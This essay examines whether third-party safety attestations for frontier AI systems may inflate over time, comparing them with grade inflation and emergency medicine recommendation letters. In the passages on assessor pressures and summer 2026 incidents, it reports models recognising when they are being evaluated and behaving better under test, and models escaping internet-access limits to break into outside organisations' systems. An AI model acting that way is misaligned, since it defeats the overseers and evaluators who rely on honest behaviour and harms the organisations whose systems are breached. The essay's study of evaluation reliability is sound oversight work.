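# Why third-party safety attestations for AI systems may inflate over time

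## What a safety attestation tells its reader, and how that can shrink

A third-party safety attestation is a written statement, by someone other than an AI system's developer, on whether the system or the developer's claims about it meet some standard of safety. Most attestations concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, built by a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People outside those companies can try the finished product but cannot see how the company trained it, what the internal tests found or how well the safeguards hold, so anyone who has to buy, insure or regulate such a system relies on an assessor who has seen more.

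Other written assessments, such as recommendation letters and performance appraisals, have often become more favorable over the years, until almost everyone received a good one and it meant little. AI attestations may inflate in the same way. A run of good verdicts does not prove this hypothesis, because good systems earn good verdicts too. Testing it requires finding out whether ratings rose because the systems got better or because the standard fell.

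### Who writes attestations and who reads them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the field probably had only a few hundred specialised staff in December 2025. Some work at non-profits. METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which looks mainly for deceptive behaviour, had 15 to 20. Others work for governments, chiefly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had more than 100 technical staff, and at its smaller American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Developers also bring in red-teamers, people or firms who attack a system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's models.

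Sources differ on what "third-party" means. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the term for independent evaluators and calls contracted ones second-party. Brundage and colleagues use it more broadly, to include assessors the company pays.

Assessors also do different kinds of work. In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished three functions: confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by different methods, and providing the developer with expertise or extra staff. Only the first two yield a judgement on a claim. A specialist who helped design a biology test has not vouched for the model, even if the developer's documents mention the help. In November 2025, OpenAI listed its forms of external testing as independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly.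 Few assessors would call a system safe outright. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* judged the science too young for evaluations to serve as certificates, so a typical attestation covers something narrower, such as whether a model can help with a particular kind of attack.

The terms that Brundage and colleagues describe leave the developer with most of the control. Taking part is voluntary. For each job, the company and the assessor negotiate a confidential contract that sets what the assessor may examine and publish, and regulators and the public rarely see it. Most assessors can only query the model through an API, an interface for outside software, and judge the answers. Early access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. The public mostly reads about the results in a system card, the developer's report on a new model's behaviour and risks, and some cards omit the method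 or even the assessor's name. The criteria for passing are often implicit. Outsiders can therefore hardly tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding, and the assessor needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

Some of this changed during 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside tests still ran through an API, but by then METR had worked briefly inside Anthropic and OpenAI as an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access close to an employee's. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four such assessors, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they give less access than the company's chief executive had pledged.

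The readers are users, business customers, investors, insurers and policymakers. Illinois state officials will soon join them by law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 act that requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including its duty to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In Europe, developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also use qualified outside evaluators where they can find them.

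### Leniency, compression and inflation

If an assessor scores systems from 1 to 10 and always gives one point more than the evidence warrants, the assessor is showing leniency, which means rating subjects too high at a given time. A reader who knows about the extra point can subtract it and loses no information. Even if every assessor added the same point, the scores would still separate better systems from worse ones. Inflation is a rise in ratings over time without a matching rise in quality, so a constant extra point is not inflation.

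Readers can't correct for inflation by subtracting a fixed amount when assessors inflate scores by different amounts. If one assessor adds two points and another adds none, an 8 may be accurate or may be an inflated 6, and a reader who doesn't know the assessor can't tell which. Information about assessors can partly solve this problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for new auditing bodies, recommends circulating anonymous, aggregate data on how evaluators perform. Readers would then learn how evaluators perform as a group, but not how the one behind a particular report performs. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each of its evaluation reports as done in partnership with the company or without its involvement, which gives readers a hint about where to look for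 leniency.

Adding a point to every rating is a bigger problem at the top of the scale, where a 9 and a 10 both become 10. Readers then can't tell the two apart, even if they know the assessor adds a point. Compression is this crowding of ratings into so few categories that unequal subjects look equal. It can occur without any drift over time, for instance if assessors rated everyone near the top from the start.

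AI attestations are vulnerable in both ways. Many have no published scale that a reader could use to work out how lenient the assessor was. And when the only possible results are acceptable and not acceptable, a lenient assessor moves weak systems straight into the top grade. The Illinois audit is close to this two-grade form. But an auditor who finds a developer short of substantial compliance must explain each deviation, and readers can learn much more from those explanations than from the verdict.

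### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how much information a reader can lose. Suppose assessors give one of two verdicts, favourable or unfavourable, and 80% of the systems they examine are sound, meaning that they actually meet the standard. Early on, 95% of the sound systems and 40% of the unsound ones get a favourable verdict. Some years later, the figures are 99% and 85%. The last column below shows a different future, in which assessors kept to the early standard and the systems improved until 98% were sound.

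| Per 1,000 systems | Early | Later: standard fell | Later: systems improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, favourable verdict | 760 | 792 | 931 |
| Unsound, favourable verdict | 80 | 170 | 8 |
| Sound, unfavourable verdict | 40 | 8 | 49 |
| Unsound, unfavourable verdict | 120 | 30 | 12 |
| Share of verdicts that are favourable | 84% | 96% | 94% |
| Chance that a favourably rated system is sound | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
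| Chance that an unfavourably rated system is unsound | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Average information in a verdict (bits) | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

A reader who has seen no attestation would put the chance that a system is sound at 0.80. Early on, 840 systems get a favourable verdict and 760 of them are sound, so a reader who sees a favourable verdict should put the chance at 760/840, or about 0.90. After the standard has fallen, 962 systems get a favourable verdict and 792 of them are sound, so the chance is only 792/962, or about 0.82.

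The last row shows informativeness, which is how much a reader's estimate should change on reading the verdict. It is measured in bits, where one bit is what a person learns from seeing the result of a fair coin flip. If a system is sound with probability p, the reader's uncertainty is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0.72 bits for p = 0.8. After an early favourable verdict, 0.45 bits remain. After an unfavourable one, 0.81 remain, because the reader is better informed but less sure than before. Weighted by how often each verdict occurs, the remaining uncertainty is 0.84 × 0.45 + 0.16 × 0.81, or about 0.51 bits. The early verdict therefore removes 0.21 bits on average, while the later one removes only about 0.05.

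Inflation mainly makes favourable verdicts less informative. An unfavourable verdict becomes slightly stronger evidence that a system is unsound, with the probability rising from 0.75 to 0.79, because hardly any sound systems now fail. But assessors issue far fewer unfavourable verdicts, 38 instead of 160, and catch only 30 of the 200 unsound systems, down from 120.

These figures also understate the problem, because the reader in the example knows that the standard has fallen. A reader who doesn't know this still believes 0.90, and so expects about one favourably rated system in ten to be unsound when the true figure is more than one in six. This mistake is a separate harm from the lost bits, and for an insurer or a government it could well be the larger one.

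The column for improved systems shows that neither a high share of favourable verdicts nor low information content proves inflation. In that column, 94% of verdicts are favourable, close to the 96% under the fallen standard, but nearly all of the favourable verdicts are correct. The verdicts also carry even fewer bits than under the fallen standard, because there was little uncertainty to resolve.

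Assessors who once passed 40% of unsound systems might come to pass 85% without anyone becoming corrupt. Some testers told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they were getting days to study a model where they used to get weeks, often through a shared connection with a usage cap. An assessor with less time finds fewer faults. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that models were learning to recognise when they were being evaluated. A model that behaves better under test than in use pushes ratings up with no rise in quality, even if the assessor is as strict as ever.

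Evaluators also want to be asked back. Because companies grant access voluntarily, Chan said, "you have to stay on their good side." Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who receives a job offer from the company during an evaluation and fears losing both the job and the next invitation if the report is anything short of glowing. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that assessors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may end up as rubber stamps.

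All of this is testimony or argument about motives, and none of it measures assessors' verdicts. Steady pressure to please clients would also make assessors only steadily lenient. For attestations to inflate, the pressure has to grow or assessors' resistance to it has to weaken. Shrinking test windows would have that effect, and so would many new assessors competing for the same few clients.

### Other reasons for uniformly good verdicts

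A system may get a good verdict because its developer fixed the faults the assessor found. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American government institutes turned up safety problems, which the developers then repaired before release. In such a case the assessor was strict and the finished system deserves its verdict, but someone who reads only the final report could easily think the assessor was lenient. Penetration testing, in which companies hire people to break into their own networks, similarly proceeds in rounds of attack and repair.

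Bad results may also go unpublished. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one way to ease developers' worries about embedded evaluators, but such clauses could let a company withdraw before the findings are published. If companies withheld three-quarters of the 160 unfavourable reports in the early column, about 95% of published verdicts would be favourable, even though no assessor had lowered any standard. A system with a favourable verdict would still have a 0.90 probability of being sound, but the public would lose those warnings. A missing report would then be a bad sign, but only to readers who knew that an assessment had taken place, and confidential contracts make that hard to know.

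Burying unfavourable reports does more harm if the developer can then hire another assessor. If a developer commissions two assessors whose errors are independent, and publishes a favourable report if either one writes it, an unsound system fails only when both reject it. That happens 36% of the time, so 64% of unsound systems receive a favourable report. The chance that a favourably rated system is sound drops from 0.90 to 0.86, though again each assessor is as strict as before. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to prevent developers from shopping for a favourable assessor.

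Another possibility is that only good developers volunteered. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators. Meta, Mistral and xAI worked with evaluators less consistently, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. If only the careful companies come forward, their good verdicts are true, but readers can't use them to judge the companies that stayed away.

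The Illinois law will require large developers to be audited and to publish the results. If the audits after 2028 are all good, developers' choices about whether to be audited or publish the results will explain little of the pattern. Redactions could still hide part of a bad audit, and developers will still choose and hire their auditors.

### Four tests

The simplest check is to count how many subjects get each grade and track how those counts change over the years. This reveals compression but, as the table shows, reveals little about its cause. The check is more useful with data on the assessments and developers missing from the ratings. Comparing the number of assessments companies began with the number they published reveals withheld reports, and a list of the developers who declined to be assessed shows how much the volunteers differ from the rest.

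For AI, the best count so far suggests that assessors do publish bad news. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, Belfer Center, November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings, of which it classed 211 as adverse. The other 909 findings can't all be counted as favourable, though. The reports also come from universities as well as government institutes and evaluation organisations, so the total may hide large differences between assessors who depend on a company's goodwill and those who don't. The study was designed to measure whether companies act on findings, rather than how readily assessors report problems. Companies gave no specific public response to 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk.

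If several assessors judge the same system separately and reach very different conclusions, some may be more lenient than others, and a reader who sees only one report has learned less than it seems. Close agreement between assessors is limited evidence that they are strict, since assessors who all depend on the same company can all be lenient. A better test would compare an assessor who works with the company to one who has nothing to lose by being strict.

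Assessors of AI systems can also disagree for innocent reasons. OpenAI, in a 2026 post on designing trustworthy outside evaluations, stresses that a result depends on the "harness", the surrounding software through which a model uses tools and keeps track of its work. Two honest assessors with different harnesses can measure different abilities in the same model. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. The test therefore needs assessors who examine the same claim under documented conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would partly meet this need. It calls on companies to take in several evaluation organisations and let them publish where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's own staff.

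Checking whether attestations predict later outcomes is a more direct test, because a good attestation should mean fewer failures afterwards. In the example, just under 10% of favourably rated systems are unsound at the start. That share rises to 18% if the standard falls and drops below 1% if the systems improve, so the failure rates would differ even though the verdicts look alike. However, it is hard to collect enough failures and to match them to what the assessor vouched for.

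An incident counts against a safety verdict only if the verdict covered what went wrong, and the incidents of summer 2026 show how hard it is to match the two. In July, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models, under test, had gained access to other organisations' systems. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside tests had until recently often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and no such test could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in saying this because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing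 holds regardless. An attestation on a released model can be accurate and still have no bearing on what an unreleased one does inside the company.

Re-rating old cases is the most direct way to tell whether ratings rose because the standard fell. Today's assessors grade files from several years back, with the dates and original grades removed. In the example, if the standard had fallen, they would pass 962 of the original 1,000 systems, where their predecessors passed 840. If the systems had improved and the standard had held, they would pass about 840 again.

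An old AI model can be re-rated only if it is still available, along with the prompts, settings and scoring rules. Brundage and colleagues found that many evaluations rely on private prompts and particular configurations that nobody fully documents. Illinois will require developers to keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, which preserves the reasoning but not necessarily the evidence behind it. An assessor who knows the attacks of 2028 may also fail a 2025 model that was sound by everything known then. That would make the old standard look laxer than it was and could hide a real decline in standards since. The re-rater should therefore apply the old criteria with the methods of the time, which is possible only if someone wrote the criteria down.

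## Recommendation letters, from open references to standardized medical forms

Recommendation letters seldom have written criteria. The writer chooses what to praise and how, usually wants the candidate to succeed, and may never hear whether the candidate lived up to the praise. In 1995 American emergency physicians tried to fix this by replacing the free-form letter with a form on which the writer ranks each candidate against others. The form has worked better in some years than in others. Doctors in other specialties have rated their students much more generously on the same form or a close copy, which gives some idea of what keeps letters informative.

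### Why writers favour their candidates

Fondness for the candidate explains some of the praise, but a writer without it would still have a reason to exaggerate. Chan, Li and Suen (2005) explained why in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, using a model of schools and employers. A school knows how good its students are, but employers see only the grades, so they can't tell a school with many good students from one that grades easily. A professor who writes letters is in the same position as the school, with the letters' readers in place of employers.

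A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a school has ten students a year. In a strong year six are excellent, in a weak year three are, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Employers pay $50,000 to someone they know to be excellent and $30,000 to someone they know to be ordinary. At first the school gives As only to excellent students, and employers trust its grades. If the school also gives As to three ordinary students in a weak year, employers see six As, conclude that the year was strong, and pay each of the six $50,000. The three ordinary students gain $20,000 each, and none of their classmates loses anything.

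Employers eventually catch on. Once the school gives six As every year, the twelve A students from a strong and a weak year include nine excellent ones, so an A means a 75% chance of excellence and employers pay $45,000 for it. The school still has no reason to go back to honest grading in a weak year. With six As its students earn $390,000 between them. With three, employers would know that the year was weak, and the total would be $360,000. In a strong year the students would earn $420,000 if the school could prove that all six As were real, but a school in a weak year would make the same assurances. (The example assumes that employers who saw seven As would suspect a weak year.)

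Over the two years the students earn $780,000, the same as under honest grading, but employers now learn less from an A. In the full model the school ends up worse off than if it could commit to honest grading. In the published version, Chan, Li and Suen (2007) attribute the loss to employers putting people in the wrong jobs because they can't interpret the grades.

In the model, leniency also spreads between schools. When one school inflates its grades, another can more easily pass off some of its mediocre students as good, perhaps because employers who see many As everywhere are more willing to believe that the year's students are unusually good. *An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) also predicts that inflation spreads, but attributes this to free riding. A university that gives a weak student a good grade helps that student and ignores that this lowers the average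 quality of everyone with a good grade.

The school in the example settles at six As every year, which is steady leniency rather than inflation, though leniency spreading from one school to the next could keep ratings rising for a while. The school can mislead employers only because they don't know how many excellent students to expect, so one possible remedy is to let them learn how strong the whole group is.

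Writers have another reason to be lenient if the candidate will read the letter. In the United States, the Buckley Amendment, a 1974 federal law, lets students see the letters in their files unless they waive the right. Confidentiality spares the writer an awkward conversation, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the model, because the writer still wants the student to get the place. Emergency medicine treats its letters as confidential and has still had trouble with leniency.

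A favourable letter can still be useful. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, studied low-skilled job seekers in South Africa, where few applicants had such letters. The researchers designed a template and encouraged young people to have a former employer fill it in. In an audit of real job applications, a letter raised callbacks by 60%, and women accounted for the effect. Employers used the letters to pick out higher-ability applicants. A second experiment, in which the researchers encouraged job seekers to obtain and use a letter, gave consistent results. J-PAL's *The Role of Reference Letters and Skill Accreditation* lists three experiments in the project, with 441, 1,267 and 498 participants aged 18 to 34 in Gauteng province.

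Job seekers have good reason to leave out a bad letter, so the letters employers saw were probably mostly favourable. Part of their value may have come from scarcity, because having a letter at all meant that a former employer had been willing to sign one. If every applicant had a letter, that advantage would disappear and employers would have to rely on differences between letters. The South African trial therefore can't show how useful letters remain after decades of use in a competitive market, as American residency programmes had used them.

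### A ranked form for emergency medicine

After medical school, American doctors train for several years as residents in a hospital programme. Students who want to enter emergency medicine first spend some weeks working in one or more emergency departments, where doctors write them recommendation letters. Residency programmes and applicants rank each other, and a national system uses the rankings to match them.

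By the mid-1990s programme directors, whose programmes each received about 500 applications a year, had trouble telling the letters apart. *A Standardized Letter of Recommendation for Residency Application* (Keim, Rein and colleagues, 1999) quotes directors who complained that "all applicants appear the same". Some directors thought that praise had been getting stronger for so long that writers felt obliged to keep up, much as the models of contagious grading predict. Nobody had counted the superlatives, though, and the paper also notes that the specialty had become more popular and its applicants had probably improved, so some of the extra praise may have been accurate.

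The Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors (CORD) set up a task force in 1995 to design a replacement. On its form, the writer gave some background, rated the student on qualities such as work ethic, ranked the student overall, and added up to 200 words of comment. For the overall ranking, the writer compared the student with other emergency medicine candidates and estimated how high the writer's own programme would place the student on its list.

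The form also addressed the central problem in the grading model. Writers had to report how many students had received the same grade in the previous year, and how often they had given the same overall recommendation. Readers could then see whether "honours" went to one student in ten or to half.

After the first season, 173 CORD members, about 70% of the membership, answered a survey about the form. Three-quarters of them thought it distinguished between candidates better than free-form letters did, and 84% found it easier to read and use. Only 16% said it had affected how their own department graded students. The respondents had just started using the form, and Keim and colleagues point out that the survey had many limitations.

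The results from the 2011–12 season were much less encouraging. *Characterization of the Council of Emergency Medicine Residency Directors' standardized letter* (2013) covers 602 forms from randomly selected applicants to three programmes. Of the 583 forms with an overall rating, 40.1% placed the student in the top 10%, and 83.2% placed the student above their peers. Writers altered the template in 12.6% of cases, left at least one question blank in 67.2%, and exceeded the recommended length for comments in nearly half.

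A percentile is easier to check than an adjective. If doctors call 40% of their students outstanding, they may well be right. If they place 40% in the top tenth, better students can't explain the figure, because only 10% of any group can be in its top tenth. Selection could explain some of it, because weak students might choose another specialty or ask for a letter elsewhere. But for selection alone to turn 10% into 40%, three-quarters of students, none of them from the top tenth, would have to go without a letter.

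*A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation* (Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues, 2025) describes how CORD tried to fix the form over the next few years. In 2012 CORD renamed it a letter of "evaluation" instead of "recommendation". It also replaced descriptions of how likely a student was to match with numerical bands such as "top 10%". It published guidelines and ran lectures and workshops for letter writers. In 2016 it moved the form to a website where nobody could alter the template and every letter went into a national database.

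Jackson, Bond and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation (SLOE)*, analysed 6,715 letters for 3,138 applicants from the website's first season, 2016–17. They found that ratings were lower and better spread than in 2011–12, with writers placing about 18% of students in the top 10%.

They have stayed close to that level since. Mannix, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *Emergency Medicine Clerkship Grading Scheme, Grade, and Rank-List Distribution*, examined the letters of everyone who applied to either of two programmes, one in Florida and one in Chicago, in 2022–23. Each letter includes the writer's report of how the department ranked all its students in the previous year, and the team used these reports rather than the applicants' own ratings. They collected one for 264 of the 277 programmes they identified. Across 6,221 students, the departments had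 put 17.6% in the top 10%, 36.5% in the rest of the top third, 34.1% in the middle third and 11.8% in the low third. If the departments had used the bands literally, the shares would have been about 10%, 23%, 33% and 33%.

Departments supplied those figures themselves and might have skewed them. *eSLOE 2.0*, by Bord, Karl and colleagues, avoided that problem by taking the ratings straight from the national database. It covered 11,789 letters for 6,543 applicants from the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. Writers had placed 20.5% of applicants in the top 10% and 10.0% in the lower third. The departments' figures and the database figures use different units, since one set counts students and the other counts letters, and a strong student may have several letters. Still, they are close enough to suggest that departments report their own ratings fairly honestly.

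Emergency medicine's letters are therefore still lenient, but there is little sign that they inflated between 2016 and 2024. They depart furthest from the guidelines in the low third, which has about a third as many students as it should.

Ratings on other parts of the form remain much more clustered near the top. In Bord and colleagues' data, between 81.7% and 85.7% of applicants got a 4 or 5 out of 5 on each professional quality, such as receptiveness to feedback, even though the instructions said that a writer's ratings over a year should typically look like a bell curve. They suggest that these ratings may be accurate, because the applicants may already be skilled in these areas. The figures alone can't show whether the ratings are accurate or inflated, because it is possible for most applicants to have a quality such as punctuality.

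A question on how much guidance the student would need as a resident raises the same difficulty in reverse. After the 2022 revision of the form, writers chose the less favourable answers more often. The specialty had become less competitive, so applicants may have been weaker. But CORD had also changed the wording of the old option, "more guidance than peers", to "moderate", with an assurance that the writer expected no major issues. Writers may have found it easier to tick a box that sounded less damaging.

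### The same form with other writers

CORD first offered its form to letter writers in any specialty, but by 1999 it recommended that only emergency physicians use it. In 2020 the pandemic kept students from travelling freely to other hospitals, so CORD created an "off-service" version that surgeons, paediatricians and others outside emergency medicine could complete.

Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution*, examined the 270 usable off-service letters that one Michigan programme received in 2020–21. The letter writers, who came from various specialties around the country, placed 61.9% of students in the top 10% and 95% in the top two bands. Of the 211 letters that included a grade, more than 90% gave honours or high pass, and none gave a low pass or a fail.

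The gap between 17.6% and 61.9% exaggerates the difference between the writers, because the lower figure covers every student a department ranked and the higher one covers only letters that students chose to submit. Bord and colleagues' 20.5% is a fairer comparison because it also comes from submitted letters. Off-service writers, however, compared the student with everyone they had worked with over the past few years, whereas Mannix and colleagues and Bord and colleagues counted estimates of where the student would stand on the department's list of applicants. Some of the excess may also be real, if students asked for letters from the doctors who had seen them at their best. Even so, a threefold gap on nearly the same scale is hard to explain by these differences alone.

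Orthopaedic surgery introduced its own standardized letter in 2017. In *How Prominent Are Gender Bias, Racial Bias, and Score Inflation*, Burkhart, Lavu and colleagues reviewed eight studies of orthopaedic letters, both free-form and standardized, covering 6,179 applicants and 18,987 letters. In two of the studies, 36% and 42% of students were rated in the top 10%. More than 87% of applicants scored in the top third. Burkhart and colleagues call such shares mathematically impossible. That is slightly too strong, because the applicants who send letters may not be representative of the students their writers compared them with, but selection would have to be extreme to produce these numbers.

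| Letters | What the researchers counted | In the top 10% | In the top third, including the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal use of the bands | – | 10% | 33% |
| Emergency medicine, 2011–12 | 602 forms, three programmes | 40.1% | 83.2% "above peers" |
| Emergency medicine, 2022–23 (Mannix and colleagues) | 6,221 students, 264 programmes | 17.6% | 54.1% |
| Emergency medicine, 2022–24 (Bord and colleagues) | 11,789 letters, national database | 20.5% | 57.7% |
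| Off-service, 2020–21 (Gowman and colleagues) | 270 letters, one programme | 61.9% | 95% |
| Orthopaedics (Burkhart and colleagues) | Studies within a review of eight | 36% and 42% | Over 87% |

A rough measure of how much this matters to readers of the letters is the most information a rating could carry if the writer never made a mistake. For bands that hold shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the students, this maximum is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. Literal use of the four bands gives 1.88 bits. The 2022–23 distribution gives almost the same figure, 1.86, because the students missing from the low third are spread over the other bands instead of concentrated in one. The off-service letters could carry at most about 1.2 bits.

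A reader who knows the 2022–23 distribution can work out what rank each label implies. If all writers were equally lenient and ranked their students correctly, "top 10%" would mean the top 18%, and "top third" would mean anywhere from there to just below the middle of the group. This doesn't work for most students with off-service letters, because nearly two-thirds of them are in the top band.

### What made the difference

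A ranked form doesn't keep ratings down by itself. Emergency physicians already had one in 2011–12, when they ranked 40% of students in the top 10%, and the off-service writers had a later version of the same form. The explanation must be what CORD changed after 2011 or who writes the letters.

CORD changed several things within a few years, for everyone at once. Hegarty and colleagues credit revisions of the form, steady messaging and training with reducing leniency, and the drop from 40% to 18% fits that account. But no group of writers kept using the old form for comparison, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the locked website, the workshops or the new wording. The website stopped people from altering the template, but whether that made them stricter is conjecture.

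Training may not have reached many writers. Mannix and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which many said that nobody had formally taught them to complete the form, and that they often didn't consult CORD's guidelines. The guidelines do address leniency. CORD's *Subspecialty Instructions*, written for emergency physicians in fields such as toxicology, ask writers to avoid grade inflation and warn that readers are often sceptical of a letter with every top box ticked. CORD's *Evaluation* form for the same group tells anyone who picks an extreme rating to discuss it in the comments.

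CORD later built a version of that last request into the website, which gave the clearest test of any single reform. From the 2024–25 season, the ratings of professional qualities started at 3 out of 5 instead of blank, and a writer who chose a 1 or a 5 saw a message asking for a written justification. Pelletier-Bui, Franzen and colleagues (2025), in *CORD Abstracts Issue 2025*, compared 5,938 letters from that season with 11,789 from the previous two. The share of students rated 5 fell by 12.3 to 19.7 percentage points, depending on the quality.

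Applicants are very unlikely to have become that much worse in a year, so the new website almost certainly caused most of the fall. CORD introduced the default and the message together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show whether the letters are now more informative. The message adds a minute's work for each 5, which a writer with a strong case will probably accept and one with a weak case may not, and that would make a 5 more informative. The default could make the ratings less informative, because a hurried writer may leave the 3 in place whatever they think of the student. Both would lower the ratings, and only a comparison with how the students later performed could show which effect was larger.

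Group authorship has weaker support. Many departments now send one letter on behalf of several faculty members, which resembles the panels some companies use to compare managers' draft ratings. Hegarty and colleagues report that letters by individuals carry slightly higher ratings than group letters. The gap shrinks or reverses when the individual is the clerkship director, who runs the students' rotation. People who write few letters a year give higher ratings than those who write many, whether they write alone or in a group. This suggests that experience with many students may matter more than the number of signatures.

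A group letter often reflects fewer opinions than its name implies, too. Love, Doty and colleagues (2020), in *The Emergency Medicine Group Standardized Letter of Evaluation as a Workplace-based Assessment*, interviewed representatives of 146 programmes that produced group letters. At 20.6% of the programmes, one faculty leader reviewed the data and made the decisions, and at 47.9%, two leaders did. At 16.4%, three or more people divided the work and assembled the parts. Only 15.1% had three or more people agree on the whole letter. Many programmes circulated a draft for comment, but Love and colleagues don't consider approval of someone else's draft a rigorous consensus. If group letters are barely stricter than individual ones, it may be because few groups deliberate.

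Another possible explanation is that emergency physicians who run residency programmes read these letters as well as write them. They use the same letters to choose their own residents, so they can recognise a useless one and bear some of the harm when letters become uninformative. They also deal with the same colleagues every year and have a reputation to protect. But an orthopaedic surgeon at a teaching hospital may read letters too, so this can't be the full explanation. It explains the off-service letters better, since a paediatrician has no use for a form about future emergency physicians.

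*Variability in Standardized Letters of Evaluation* (Gore, Hegarty and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test. It compared two groups of emergency physicians using 3,687 letters for applicants to five programmes in 2022–23. Faculty at hospitals with an emergency residency wrote 3,526 of the letters, and physicians at hospitals without one wrote 161. The physicians at hospitals without a residency gave 91% of students the top rating for taking a history and examining a patient, compared with 74% for residency faculty. They also gave more students the top rating for work ethic (71% against 50%) and expected more to need only minimal guidance (51% against 34%).

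Gore and colleagues excluded anyone who had written fewer than five letters the year before, which makes unfamiliarity with the form a less likely explanation. However, they didn't match the students, and the two kinds of hospital may attract different ones. They also didn't measure the writers' experience beyond that cut-off. The result would look the same whether reading letters makes people stricter writers or residency faculty are stricter for some other reason, such as having more students to compare. The two groups gave almost identical ratings for skill at common emergency procedures. Rating a procedure may leave less room for generosity than judging character, though nobody has tested that either.

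Gowman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for their off-service letters. The students chose the writers and had good reason to pick someone who would rate them highly. Students can't choose who completes the ordinary emergency letter, because only certain faculty members or groups may do so. Gowman and colleagues also suggest that off-service writers didn't know the form well and may have felt sorry for students whose training the pandemic had disrupted. These explanations are all conjectures, but the effect of letting students choose the writer would be easy to test. A programme could compare letters from doctors the students chose with letters from doctors it assigned, in the same hospital and season.

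### Hawks and doves

The national averages hide large differences between departments. *Hawks and doves in standardized letters of evaluation* (2024), the main study of these differences, uses 20,407 letters written between 2016 and 2021 at institutions that produced at least ten a year. Hawks are strict raters and doves are generous ones. Depending on the year, between 35% and 50% of institutions had a neutral pattern of ratings, and most of the others were doves or extreme doves. In every year, fewer than half of institutions adhered closely to CORD's guidelines.

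In Mannix and colleagues' data, the typical department put 16.4% of its students in the top 10%, but a quarter of departments put no more than 10.7% there and another quarter put at least 25.2%. The typical department put 8.8% in the low third, and at least a quarter of departments put nobody there. A student in the middle of the class could be placed in a different band by training at a different hospital.

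Readers can partly correct for these differences, since each letter shows how the department rated its students the year before. A "top 10%" counts for less from a department that gives it to a quarter of its students. The correction is rough for small departments. The median department in Mannix and colleagues' study put only three students in its top band, so one unusually good year could make a strict department look lenient. Burkhart and colleagues want orthopaedics to print each writer's average and spread of scores next to the letter, so that readers can make a similar correction.

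Letter writers probably use the lower third so rarely because they fear harming students. Hansroth, Davis and colleagues (2020) studied 781 applicants to a single programme and found that 35% had at least one ranking in the lower third. Those applicants had 79% lower odds of matching into emergency medicine than the rest. They may also have been weaker in other ways, so the ranking itself may not explain the whole difference, but a writer ranking a borderline student is unlikely to consider this.

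This creates a trap much like the one in the grading model. The fewer students are rated in the low third, the more alarming that rating looks and the more reluctant writers become to use it. If every department put a third of its students in the band, readers would see the rating as normal for many future doctors. But a department that does this first exposes its students to readers who still treat the rating as a red flag. Hegarty and colleagues cite research suggesting that departments can follow the guidelines without making their applicants likely to go unmatched. If that holds up, it weakens the case for rating leniently. CORD could also make every department change at once by capping the top band, as the US Army does with its officers' ratings, but so far it has relied on instructions and prompts.

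More widely spread ratings are useful only if they reflect real differences between students, and there is little evidence on whether they do. *Choosing the Right Resident*, an editorial that accompanied Jackson and colleagues' results, noted that no definitive data showed whether the form predicts how residents perform. Love and colleagues cite a single study that ranked the form among the best predictors. Hegarty and colleagues describe the published research as limited, with small samples and, in two studies, unvalidated outcome measures.

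They do report more promising national data from a 2025 conference. An algorithm scored each applicant's letters for competitiveness, and the score was clearly associated with residents' later performance ratings and with whether they finished the programme. The performance ratings are a somewhat weak test, since they also come from faculty who may rate harshly or leniently, but programme completion is harder to inflate. The score also combines all of an applicant's letters, so the result doesn't show how far to trust a single "top 10%" from one department.

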